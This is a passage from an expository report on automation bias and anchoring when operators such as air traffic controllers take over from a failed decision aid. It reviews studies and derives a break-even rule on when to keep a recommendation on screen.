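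Mastrianni and colleagues found no sign that decisions were less accurate with wrong recommendations than with correct ones, apparently because the recommendations arrived late. In about a third of the decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved to the next patient before it appeared. In the 71 cases where clinicians were still there to see a wrong recommendation, they switched to a wrong answer only twice. Correct recommendations also rarely changed answers. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15 of 203 cases.

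The timing of the answers also makes it hard to credit the recommendations with the whole improvement. The two displays were identical until the narrator finished, yet final answers given before then were right 64 per cent of the time in cases that would later show a recommendation and 55 per cent of the time in cases that would not. Part of this gap arose because when clinicians corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation, that mistake no longer counted among the early answers. But only a few dozen answers changed, so chance or differences between the cases may also have contributed.

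Eighteen of the clinicians took the recommendations into account and 12 ignored them. One emergency doctor found disagreement with the AI useful because it forced a second look. Others worried about the legal or team consequences of going against the AI, and a surgical resident thought junior doctors might be afraid to. An experiment with anonymous answers can't measure that pressure, but designers should expect some of it wherever a recommendation stays visible to colleagues or goes into a record.

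*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes how pilots used advice when choosing where to divert. Some deliberately ignored the recommendations until they had reached a decision, then looked for confirmation. Others checked their own options first and used the recommendations as a fallback. People who work like this lose relatively little when a recommendation is wrong, but they also save less time when it is right.

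### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differed in several ways that matter at a takeover:

| Experiment | Evidence for checking the advice | Chance to correct a wrong step | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Schroeder: pilots | Shaking of the aircraft and controls | Little, once the aircraft stalled | The aid's output |
| Banerjee and colleagues: online participants | Video after each action | Up to 20 actions | The robot, and on some turns the suggestions |
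| Skitka: students | Gauges and a map that were always right | None within an event | The aid's output |
| Mastrianni and colleagues: clinicians | Spoken report, and a display of the findings | Until time ran out | Some of the AI's recommendations |

Time pressure alone does not explain the results. The pilots and the clinicians both had to decide quickly, but wrong advice was disastrous for the pilots and had almost no visible effect on the clinicians.

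Expertise doesn't explain them either, because commercial pilots and air traffic controllers did worse when their aids were wrong, just as students did. Training probably matters more for using status information. A pilot who learns that the tailplane is iced knows a procedure for that, but an online participant who reads that an object is not visible may not know what the robot should do next. This would explain why status information helped the pilots while the diagnoses did so little for the people rescuing the robot. It also gives designers a reason to prefer status information for trained operators, whose training may not protect them from bad recommendations.

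The harm a single wrong step can do helps explain the gap between the pilots and the robot operators. A bad suggestion usually used up one or two of a robot operator's 20 actions, and the next video showed that it had not worked. The researchers had also chosen the bad suggestions at random from actions that the robot could safely complete. In the icing experiment, a wrong command could call for the response to the opposite problem. A fallible recommendation may still be worth showing if the operator can undo a mistaken step, but its average accuracy is much less reassuring if one step can be fatal.

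The students followed two thirds of the wrong instructions, whereas the clinicians hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one, although both groups had good evidence available. The clinicians had heard most of the evidence, and usually made up their minds, before the recommendation appeared. The students received the instruction while they were busy with the joystick, and could act on it without looking at a gauge. The clinicians also received wrong recommendations only in borderline cases, where the better answer was less obvious. These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that it matters whether people have used the evidence before they see the advice, and not only whether the evidence is available.

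Operators may look at the evidence and still follow a wrong recommendation. Skitka distinguishes people who never seek out contradictory information from people who notice it but give it less weight than the automation. Someone may also look at the right gauge without taking in the reading. Showing C's altitude next to the recommendation makes the check easier, so it mainly helps people who would otherwise not have looked.

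None of these experiments reproduced the controller's takeover, in which an alarm signals that the adviser has failed while its recommendation is still on the screen. The alarm might make people check the recommendation more carefully, or it might make them reject a good manoeuvre. A general warning did not stop Skitka's students from following bad instructions, but an alarm at the moment of failure is more specific and harder to forget.

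The controller's situation is between the pilot's and the robot operator's. If A begins to climb towards C, the controller can still send a new instruction, as long as someone notices in time. The controller can easily check the recommendation against the radar label when the aid has crashed or miscalculated, but this check doesn't work when the altitude on the label is wrong.

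## Anchoring on advice, and asking for the operator's judgement first

A controller may still remember a recommendation that was blanked when the alarm sounded. Anchoring experiments suggest that a recommendation such as "climb to 37,000 feet" can keep affecting the controller's choice even after they have decided to ignore it.

### How an anchor works

In the best-known anchoring experiment, which Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among people who saw 65, although the number had no bearing on the question.

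Tversky and Kahneman explained this as insufficient adjustment. People start from the value in front of them and move away from it until they reach an answer that seems plausible, and they usually stop too soon. This would explain why a controller who rejects 37,000 feet might settle on 36,000.

Other psychologists attribute the effect to selective recall. To reject a value, a person has to consider whether it might be right, and this brings to mind facts that fit it. The controller who considers the climb may remember that A's pilot asked for a higher altitude earlier. After rejecting 37,000 feet, the controller still has that request in mind, and it makes some other climb look better than a left turn. Strack and Mussweiler developed this account in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). They asked some people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether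 he died before or after the age of 140. Both ages are clearly wrong, yet the two groups' average guesses at his age at death were about 50 and 67.

Both explanations may be true, but they suggest different remedies. If people adjust too little, a controller with more time and motivation should move further from the anchor. If people recall selectively, the controller would need to do something more specific, such as naming a reason against the climb or naming a different kind of manoeuvre.

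### A worked example

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give a standard formula for the pull of advice on a numerical judgement:

final judgement = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

The weight of advice, w, is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

Suppose the aid last recommended turning A 10 degrees to the right, so that it would pass behind B. Two minutes later the aircraft are much closer together, and A needs a turn of at least 25 degrees. A controller who had never seen the recommendation would choose 30. A controller who gives the old recommendation a weight of 0.4 chooses 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 degrees, and A passes too close to B. Any weight above 0.25 makes the turn too small.

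Giving advice a weight of 0.5 can be sensible, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates tends to cancel out their errors. Rosbach and colleagues cite research showing that people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. At a takeover, though, the right weight may be zero, and a controller who gave the advice a weight of 0.3 would still turn A only 24 degrees.

### Pathologists and an AI that counts tumour cells

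Rosbach and colleagues measured this weight among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

The study measured automation bias and anchoring separately. For automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for a common DNA test. They counted the cases in which an expert's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold when working alone, but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw an AI estimate there. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7 per cent. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right or the expert had already been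 wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where the AI could have caused this error. In another 29 cases, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

To measure anchoring, the researchers used every estimate, whether or not it crossed the threshold. An expert who moves from 40 to 50 per cent because the AI gave 60 has shifted towards the AI, but the shift does not affect the automation bias count. In a regression of the experts' final answers, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

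Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 cases each, but the errors in those cases were larger with it (28 percentage points on average, compared with 19). The weight experts gave the AI's figure rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The AI reduced the experts' average error, so much of that weight was probably sensible use of good advice. Some of it may not have come from the AI, because the experts were looking at the same tissue and a second look could have brought them closer to the AI's figure without seeing it. The study had no group that repeated the task unaided to test for this. In the study, the experts still moved towards the AI's figure when it was worse than their own, though less.

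### When the advice is no longer visible

The pathologists could see the AI's figure while they answered. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested something closer to removing the recommendation from the screen. They asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases from witness testimony. A simulated AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the testimony. One group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a verdict on a new screen that did not show it. The other group gave a verdict before seeing the rating.

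The AI's rating still affected people's verdicts after it was removed from the screen, making them less accurate when it was wrong and more accurate when it was right. In the third case, where the rating was wrong, 37 per cent of the people who had seen it gave an accurate verdict, compared with 66 per cent of those who hadn't. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63 per cent of the people who had seen its rating got both cases right, compared with 35 per cent of those who hadn't.

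With the wrong rating in front of them, only 25 of the 150 people accepted it, while 67 chose "medium", halfway between the AI's rating and the one the evidence supported. People in doubt might choose medium anyway, but a second experiment with 260 people and a scale from 0 to 100 found a similar shift toward the AI's rating. When the testimony pointed to innocence, people who had seen the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 among those who had not seen it. Some of this difference may come from a wish to stay consistent, because the people who saw the rating had already given one answer with it in view. They also had no alarm to warn them that the AI had failed.

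Even after a clear correction, people may keep relying on the original information. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, though they did so less when the later report also gave another cause. An alarm that reads "aid failed" resembles a correction with no replacement. A message that the aid had the wrong altitude for C would give the controller something else to reason from.

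### Learning the machine's mistakes

The anchors so far were single values, but someone who works with an automated adviser for months may also learn its patterns of error. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify simulated tissue samples as diseased or healthy by judging whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI put a label above each sample. The labels were always wrong for samples with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones, and correct for all others. People working without the AI misclassified only about 6 per cent of these 40/60 samples.

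In an experiment with 199 people, those using the AI misclassified 35 per cent of the difficult samples. After the AI was removed, they still misclassified 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for people who had never used it. In another experiment, participants were told that the AI was now off, but their error rate fell only from 37 per cent with the AI to 33 per cent without it, even though about 80 per cent of them had noticed the AI making mistakes. Participants in that experiment also tended to repeat the AI's error on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

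Practising without the AI first did not protect people from its errors. Their error rate on the difficult samples was 7 per cent when they worked alone and rose to 37 per cent once they had the AI. Manual training may therefore not protect controllers from an aid's systematic errors later.

Vicente and Matute suggest that the participants may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned an incorrect rule from the labels. The participants never received feedback on their answers, so they could keep following a wrong rule more easily than in a job where mistakes become obvious. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports the same kind of learning in several other tasks, where people who repeatedly dealt with a biased AI became more biased themselves.

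Warnings seem to help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task with 175 students and told some of them beforehand that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. While the AI was running, these students misclassified 13 per cent of the difficult samples, compared with 29 per cent for students who were not told. After it was disconnected, the figures were 7 and 19 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A more general warning reduced the learned bias in a later experiment, but in a third, people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone throughout. All of these warnings came before the task, so they support training operators on an aid's known faults rather than relying on the alarm alone.

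### A suggestion can narrow the search

Part of choosing a manoeuvre is thinking of the options. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave airline pilots a computer tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather. One version calculated the consequences of routes the pilots sketched. Other versions also proposed routes, either automatically or after the pilot had set some requirements.

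In one case the computer proposed a poor route because its program did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received this suggestion early were more likely to accept the route than pilots who had to sketch their own, and the suggestion biased how they evaluated the alternatives. Pilots who sketched had to explore the map before they could commit to a route.

This is the anchoring study closest to the controller's job, since professionals had to work out a route for an aircraft. But the suggestion stayed available throughout, so the experiment does not show how quickly the pilots would have widened their search if the suggestion had disappeared. Some evidence from writing suggests that the narrowing can last. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised experiments in which people who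 wrote with AI help produced less diverse ideas even after they lost it.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

If early advice shapes the search for an answer, an obvious remedy is to have the operator answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

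Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think before accepting the suggestion. They had to choose an answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to get it.

When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its suggestion straight away named the right ingredient in only 8 per cent of their answers. The figure was 27 per cent with the three thinking designs and 49 per cent with no AI. The designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than a delay or a button.

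Across all the questions, the thinking designs made almost no difference (57 per cent correct, compared with 56). They helped when the AI was wrong, so they must have done some harm when it was right, and the averages imply a drop from roughly 72 to 67 per cent on those questions. The gain would be larger in a control room where people take over mainly because the advice has gone wrong. Where the usual fault is a broken data link, asking for the controller's judgement first would mostly deprive them of good advice.

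*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs, checking each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, and eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results at once agreed in 71 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for those who had diagnosed first.

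The pull can be estimated more clearly from the AI's display, which showed a red triangle next to any finding given a confidence of at least 60 per cent. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much alike on an X-ray. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 48 per cent of the findings just above the threshold and 20 per cent of those just below it, a gap of 28 points. Among those who made their own diagnosis first, the gap was 15 points. The triangle apparently caused much of the difference. The pull was weak for findings that needed immediate medical care, which is somewhat reassuring for emergencies.

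In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked through difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some consulted it from the start, and others recorded their own assessment before they saw the AI's. The doctors scored 75 per cent without the AI, and both groups scored higher with it.

The table compares the two orders in these experiments and in the one by Agudo and colleagues. The figures are percentages of correct answers or, for Everett and colleagues, of the available marks. Fogliato and colleagues' figures for wrong advice cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

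| Experiment | AI wrong: AI first | AI wrong: judgement first | All cases: AI first | All cases: judgement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (all three thinking designs) | 8 | 27 | 56 | 57 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 62 | 66 | 91 | 90 |
| Agudo and colleagues | 34 | 43 | No figure | No figure |
| Everett and colleagues | No figure | No figure | 85 | 82 |

Only the 19-point difference in the top row is statistically reliable. Asking people for their own judgement first probably protects somewhat against wrong advice, but much less among the experts than among people choosing ingredients online.

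In the study by Agudo and colleagues, people who judged first were right 66 per cent of the time before they saw the machine's wrong rating, but only 43 per cent gave an accurate final answer after seeing it. Asking operators for their own judgement first is not much use if they abandon it when the machine gives a different answer.

### People can anchor on their own answer too

The radiologists who diagnosed first had the opposite problem: they rarely followed the AI, although it was right more often than they were. After seeing its answers, they changed only 70 of their own 10,560, about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI disagreed, so their final answers were almost the same as they would have been without it.

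Someone who has committed to an answer has a reason to defend it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from an AI's. The odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by about 40 per cent for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. This analysis was unplanned and covered only 27 people. *First Impressions* (2026) similarly found that shoppers paid less attention to an AI summary when they had already formed an opinion from customer reviews.

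When the AI is good, this stubbornness can lead to worse decisions. Everett and colleagues found no clear difference in overall scores between doctors who saw the AI's advice first and doctors who judged first. But those who saw the advice first scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. Doctors who judged first still gained from the AI. After they consulted it, their scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

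The operator's judgement can also influence the AI. The doctors who judged first pasted their assessment into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen the doctor's answer. A controller who enters a climb and then sees the aid recommend one too would take that as confirmation, even if the aid was only repeating the entry. Designers can avoid this by having the aid compute its advice before it receives the operator's choice.

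### Time and acceptance

Asking first took little extra time in these experiments. The radiologists spent a median of 139 seconds on each X-ray when they diagnosed first and 152 when they didn't, but individuals varied so much that a study of 19 people could have missed a moderate difference. The doctors took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI first, a difference that could also be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

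Users may like the procedure less. The radiologists who diagnosed first found the AI less useful, understandably, since they hardly used it. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the thinking designs as more complex, and that when the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. But over 90 per cent of the doctors said they would use the tool in their daily work, whichever order they had used. So users won't necessarily dislike the procedure, though those doctors had volunteered for a study of AI and had no emergency to deal with.

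### Why a takeover is harder

All the experiments on asking first used desk judgements, such as reading an X-ray or assessing a defendant, in which the case does not change while the person thinks. The studies of tumour cells, learned bias and corrected information also used desk judgements. Layton and colleagues used a flight-planning task, but their pilots were not flying the aircraft. None of these studies tested people controlling something by hand just after automation failed. The earlier experiments with iced aircraft and air traffic used control tasks, but they tested wrong advice and did not ask for a judgement first.

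The most serious objection is that an operator with only seconds to act cannot use the procedure. A driver may have only two or three seconds, so the emergency would be over before a 30-second wait ended. Even a quick entry on a screen takes the operator's eyes and one hand off the task. When there is more time, the operator's judgement can become outdated as the traffic moves, and so can the aid's recommendation.

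Asking first also comes too late if the operator has already read the advice. The controller saw "climb to 37,000 feet" before the alarm, and being asked to enter a manoeuvre won't undo that. Asking first can still protect the controller's judgement about a conflict for which the aid had not yet shown any advice. To get an independent judgement about every conflict, the designer would have to withhold the aid's advice in normal operation as well, which would slow work somewhat every day.

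If operators have already read the advice, a more promising idea is to ask them to consider a different kind of action. Buçinca and colleagues mention explicitly ruling out an alternative as one way to make people think before they decide. For example, a controller could be required to consider one turn before sending any climb instruction. This addresses selective recall directly, but it needs testing in a task where the situation keeps changing.

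### A rule based on the time available

Before deciding to ask for the operator's judgement first, a designer can add up the time the whole sequence takes. Suppose the controller takes 90 seconds to find the conflict between A and B, 30 to choose and enter a manoeuvre, 20 to compare it with the aid's recommendation and 30 to instruct the pilot, and that A then needs a minute to move clear. The total is 230 seconds, which is short enough if the controller has six minutes left but too long if only three remain.

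The following rule applies when the operator has not yet read the advice and the advice is reliable enough after the failure to be worth showing. The time limits are rough estimates, and a designer should replace them with times measured when the system's own operators take over.

- **Less than about ten seconds:** do not ask for a judgement. The designer must decide in advance whether the recommendation appears, because the operator has no time to compare two answers.
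- **Ten seconds to about two minutes:** show the situation first and let the operator call up the recommendation with one key. The button worked about as well as answering first in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, and an operator who is short of time can use it at once.
- **More than about two minutes, if the whole sequence fits:** ask for a manoeuvre, then show the live recommendation beside it. Set a cut-off after which the recommendation appears even if the operator has entered nothing, early enough to leave time to carry it out.

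## Calculating and testing whether the recommendation should stay on the screen

Advice is worth showing after a failure only if it is right often enough that the help operators get from correct advice outweighs the harm from wrong advice. A designer with estimates of both effects can calculate the minimum accuracy.

### The break-even rule

The calculation uses four quantities. Accuracy here means the share of takeovers in which the operator takes a safe action in time.

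- q is reliability after failure: how often the recommendation is correct at a takeover.
- a0 is the operator's accuracy without the recommendation.
- ac is the operator's accuracy when a correct recommendation is on the screen.
- aw is the operator's accuracy when a wrong one is.

If the recommendation stays up, operators see correct advice in a fraction q of takeovers and wrong advice in the rest:

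accuracy with advice = q × ac + (1 − q) × aw

Showing the advice raises accuracy when this is greater than a0. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

q > (a0 − aw) ÷ (ac − aw)

If operators easily recognize wrong advice, aw is close to a0, and even a fairly unreliable recommendation is worth showing. The recommendation has to be right almost every time to be worth showing if correct advice adds little to what operators already know, because ac is then close to a0.

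*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) measured accuracy under the same three conditions in a simulated air traffic task. Compared with working by hand, people detected conflicts more accurately when the aid was correct and made more errors when it was incorrect.

Suppose controllers resolve 75 per cent of conflicts safely without a recommendation, 90 per cent with a correct one and 50 per cent with a wrong one. Experiments have produced gaps of about this size and larger. The threshold is (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.625, so the recommendation must be right in more than five takeovers out of eight for showing it to help. The same formula gives the 83 per cent that the icing displays would have needed, using accuracies of 0.70 without a recommendation, 0.82 with a correct one and 0.11 with a wrong one.

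### Two faults behind one alarm

Now suppose the alarm can have two causes. If the actuator (the data link) is broken, q is 0.95. If a bad sensor gives the aid a false altitude for aircraft C, q is 0.40.

| Cause of the takeover | q | Accuracy with the recommendation | Accuracy without it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken actuator | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 | Show |
| Bad sensor | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.75 | Remove |
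| Either, equally likely | 0.675 | 0.77 | 0.75 | Show, for a slight gain |

If the designer cannot tell the causes apart, q is the average of 0.95 and 0.40. Always showing the recommendation then gives 770 safe outcomes in 1,000 takeovers, and never showing it gives 750. A system that could identify the cause would show the recommendation after actuator faults and hide it after sensor faults, which would give 815 safe outcomes. Diagnosing the fault would therefore add 45 safe outcomes to the better fixed policy, more than twice the 20 gained by choosing that policy over the other.

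The diagnosis is worth using if it identifies the right cause more than about 59 per cent of the time. If it is right nine times out of ten, the total is still 804. But some systems cannot diagnose themselves, and an AI model may not even signal that it has failed.

With these figures, a designer who cannot tell the causes apart should remove the recommendation if sensor faults cause more than about 59 per cent of takeovers.

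### Unequal harms and saved time

So far every mistake has counted the same. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* describes an expected-value method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It takes the probabilities of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of each decision, and the prior probability of a failure. The break-even rule can take costs into account in the same way if the designer replaces each accuracy with the average harm per takeover. With h0 for no advice, hc for correct advice and hw for wrong advice, showing the recommendation reduces harm when

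q > (hw − h0) ÷ (hw − hc)

Suppose an ordinary mistake, such as turning A too late, counts as one unit of harm. A mistake made after wrong advice counts as three, because it may send A towards an aircraft that nobody is watching. The accuracies stay the same, so h0 is 0.25, hc is 0.10 and hw is 0.50 × 3 = 1.50. The threshold rises from 0.625 to 0.89. The recommendation still meets the threshold after an actuator fault, but no longer does when the cause is unknown.

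Time pressure usually lowers the threshold. Accuracy here counts a safe action taken too late as a failure, so a tighter deadline changes all three figures. With three minutes left instead of six, accuracy might fall to 0.60 without advice, 0.88 with correct advice and 0.40 with wrong advice. It falls most without advice because controllers without advice have the most work to do. The threshold would then drop to 0.42, and showing the recommendation when the cause is unknown would raise accuracy by about 12 percentage points instead of two.

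Saving time can also help operators with other tasks. If a controller who saves 30 seconds on A and B resolves one more conflict in 3 of every 100 takeovers, the designer can subtract 0.03 from the numerator of the original formula, which lowers the threshold from 0.625 to 0.55. The designer should subtract only benefits that the accuracy figures leave out. Operators may also save time by not checking the advice, so the designer should measure time saved and errors with the same display.

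### Why accuracy in normal operation does not give q

A manufacturer may report that an aid is right 98 per cent of the time. Suppose it makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Controllers notice 100 of the wrong ones and take over. Unrelated faults cause another 50 takeovers while a correct recommendation is on the screen. The aid was right in only 50 of the 150 takeovers, so q is 0.33 rather than 0.98.

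The general formula is Bayes' rule, in which r is accuracy over all recommendations, tc is the probability that a takeover follows a correct one and tw the probability that it follows a wrong one:

q = r × tc ÷ (r × tc + (1 − r) × tw)

q equals r only when tc and tw are equal. For an aid that is right 98 per cent of the time, q falls below 0.625 once a takeover is about 29 times as likely after a wrong recommendation as after a correct one. That ratio is easy to reach where people take over mainly because they have noticed an error. In those takeovers the controller already distrusts the advice, so aw will probably be higher than 0.50. This is a reason to estimate all the quantities separately for each cause of takeover.

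*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI model that judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model passed the photographs it was least certain about to people. It was right on 97.8 per cent of the photographs it kept, but on only 57.7 per cent of those it handed over. Any automation that gives up control at the limit of its abilities is likely to show a similar drop in accuracy.

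The researchers then asked 198 people online to judge 80 of the photographs that the model had handed over. When people saw the model's answer, they gained 5.1 percentage points if it was right and lost 8.7 if it was wrong. They also did worse unaided on the photographs that the model got wrong (about 50 per cent correct, compared with 66), so a single value of a0 would be misleading. In that situation it is better to measure the gain and the loss separately, each against unaided performance on the same cases:

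q > loss from wrong advice ÷ (gain from correct advice + loss from wrong advice)

The threshold is therefore 8.7 ÷ 13.8, or about 63 per cent. A designer who used 97.8 per cent would show the model's answer, but the right figure, 57.7 per cent, is below the threshold, so the answer should stay hidden. The threshold applies only roughly to a takeover with an alarm, because the gain and loss come from photographs shown to people who weren't told that the model had handed them over. When people were told, seeing the model's answer still lowered their accuracy, from 61.9 to about 59 per cent.

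### When the advice and the controls share a sensor

One bad sensor can cause both the controls to fail and the advice to be wrong, which makes it a common cause. Engineers sometimes multiply the probabilities of the two failures as if they were independent. If the controls fail on 1 flight in 1,000 and the advice is wrong on 2 in 100, they would calculate that both go wrong together on 2 flights in 100,000. That figure can be too low when the failures share a cause.

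Suppose a fault in a shared sensor causes 40 per cent of takeovers, and the advice is right in only 10 per cent of those. In the other takeovers it is right 98 per cent of the time, as usual. Then q = 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.63, which barely reaches the break-even point even though the aid looked almost perfect. Testing the advice software by itself would not reveal the problem, because its calculations are correct.

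If the radar label shows the same false altitude for C, a controller without the recommendation may choose the same climb. Both a0 and aw are then low and close together, so removing the recommendation makes little difference. Removing it helps when the operator has better information than the aid. To check this, a designer can trace every input to the controls, the advice and the displays, and mark those that share a source, power supply, clock or database. If one source feeds all three, a second, independent altitude reading would help more than any rule about recommendations.

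### Published reliability thresholds

Several researchers have looked for a general level of reliability above which an aid helps. In *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) analysed 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They plotted each aid's reliability against the difference it made to performance, and the fitted line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.65. An earlier analysis by Wickens and Dixon had put the crossing at 0.70.

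| Evidence | Reliability needed for the aid to help |
|---|---|
| Wickens and Dixon: 35 comparisons from 16 studies | 0.70 (95 per cent interval 0.63 to 0.77) |
| Rein and colleagues: 34 comparisons from 12 studies | 0.65 (95 per cent interval 0.39 to 0.72) |
| Bondi and colleagues: photographs that a model handed over | About 0.63, from the break-even rule |
| Sarter and Schroeder: pilots with ice on the aircraft | About 0.83, from the break-even rule |

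Bartlett and McCarley's results in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* are consistent with these figures. Aids that were right 85 or 96 per cent of the time improved people's performance, but one that was right 60 per cent of the time did not.

The similarity between the two reviews' figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine of the studies appear in both. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation Rein and colleagues found in how much the aids helped. Only two of their 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, the data would contain no crossing point. Only one of the 12 studies involved air traffic control.

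Rein and colleagues warn that even an aid with a reliability of 0.80 or 0.90 may harm experienced controllers, who already perform well without one. Under the break-even rule, the threshold rises with the operator's unaided accuracy. If ac and aw stay at 0.90 and 0.50, the threshold is 0.25 for an operator whose unaided accuracy is 0.60, but 0.875 for one whose unaided accuracy is 0.85. Experts may also be better at resisting wrong advice. If their aw is 0.70, the threshold falls to 0.75, which is still above both reviews' estimates.

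Reliability also depends on what engineers count. Rein and colleagues examined a conflict probe, a program that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. In tests on traffic near Washington, its best reliability was 0.96 when the analysis credited it for every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, and 0.19 without that credit. Many of those pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them. Similarly, a designer who estimates q should exclude quiet moments in which any recommendation would have been safe.

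Most of the aids in these reviews pointed out something such as a target or a hazard, and did not recommend an action. The thresholds also describe aids in ordinary use, so they are useful mainly for checking a designer's own measurements. If those measurements give a threshold of 0.20, something may be wrong with the test.

### What the RCRAFT framework adds

A recommendation can pass the break-even test and still be a poor addition to a warning system, for instance because nobody has settled who is responsible for following it. RCRAFT is a framework for comparing automation designs by their resources, control transitions, responsibility, authority, and the functions and tasks of the system and its users. Its developers used it to compare the Airbus A350's existing flight warning system with a redesign that also gave pilots recommendations in unusual situations.

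The analyst begins with a task model, a step-by-step description of what the user and the system each do, and adds the RCRAFT attributes to it. For the controller's aid, this would mean asking:

- Resources: what information does the controller need to judge the climb, and is it on the screen?
- Control transitions: who or what can start a takeover, and how does the controller know that it is complete?
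- Responsibility: who answers for the result if the controller follows a wrong recommendation?
- Authority: can the aid still transmit an instruction after the alarm?
- Functions and tasks: does the recommendation remove a step from the controller's work, or add the step of checking it?

Answering these questions can expose a bad design before anyone builds it, such as a takeover that lets both the controller and the aid instruct the same aircraft. But the framework does not show how likely the advice is to be correct or how often people follow it when it is wrong. A designer could use RCRAFT to narrow the options to two or three, then choose between them using the break-even rule and a simulator test.

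### Measuring the quantities in a simulator

Engineers can estimate q without any operators. They replay recorded traffic through the real software, introduce one fault at a time and save the recommendation that would be on the screen at the takeover. They then run the traffic forward to see whether following that recommendation would have kept the aircraft apart. Each run takes little time, so they can do hundreds for each fault and weight the results by how often each fault occurs. The estimate leaves out any fault nobody thought of, so it will often be too favourable.

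The other quantities need people. A test with four groups, to which the experimenter assigns operators at random, gives all of them:

| | The recommendation stays | The recommendation disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Fault after which the aid is correct | ac | a0 for these cases |
| Fault after which the aid is wrong | aw | a0 for these cases |

All four groups train and work with the same aid until the takeover, and hear the same alarm. The traffic should be identical across each row, so that any difference comes from the display. Separate groups are necessary because an operator who has already handled a conflict with the recommendation cannot handle the same conflict afresh without it. Testing a display of status information requires two more groups. The wrong recommendations should be ones the software produced under the injected faults, since errors chosen at random may be much easier or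 harder to notice.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that measuring a0 with people who have never used the aid can be misleading, though it may seem simpler. In the study, 259 clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem with three common causes. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of each cause. For one group, the AI withheld the estimates that were likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

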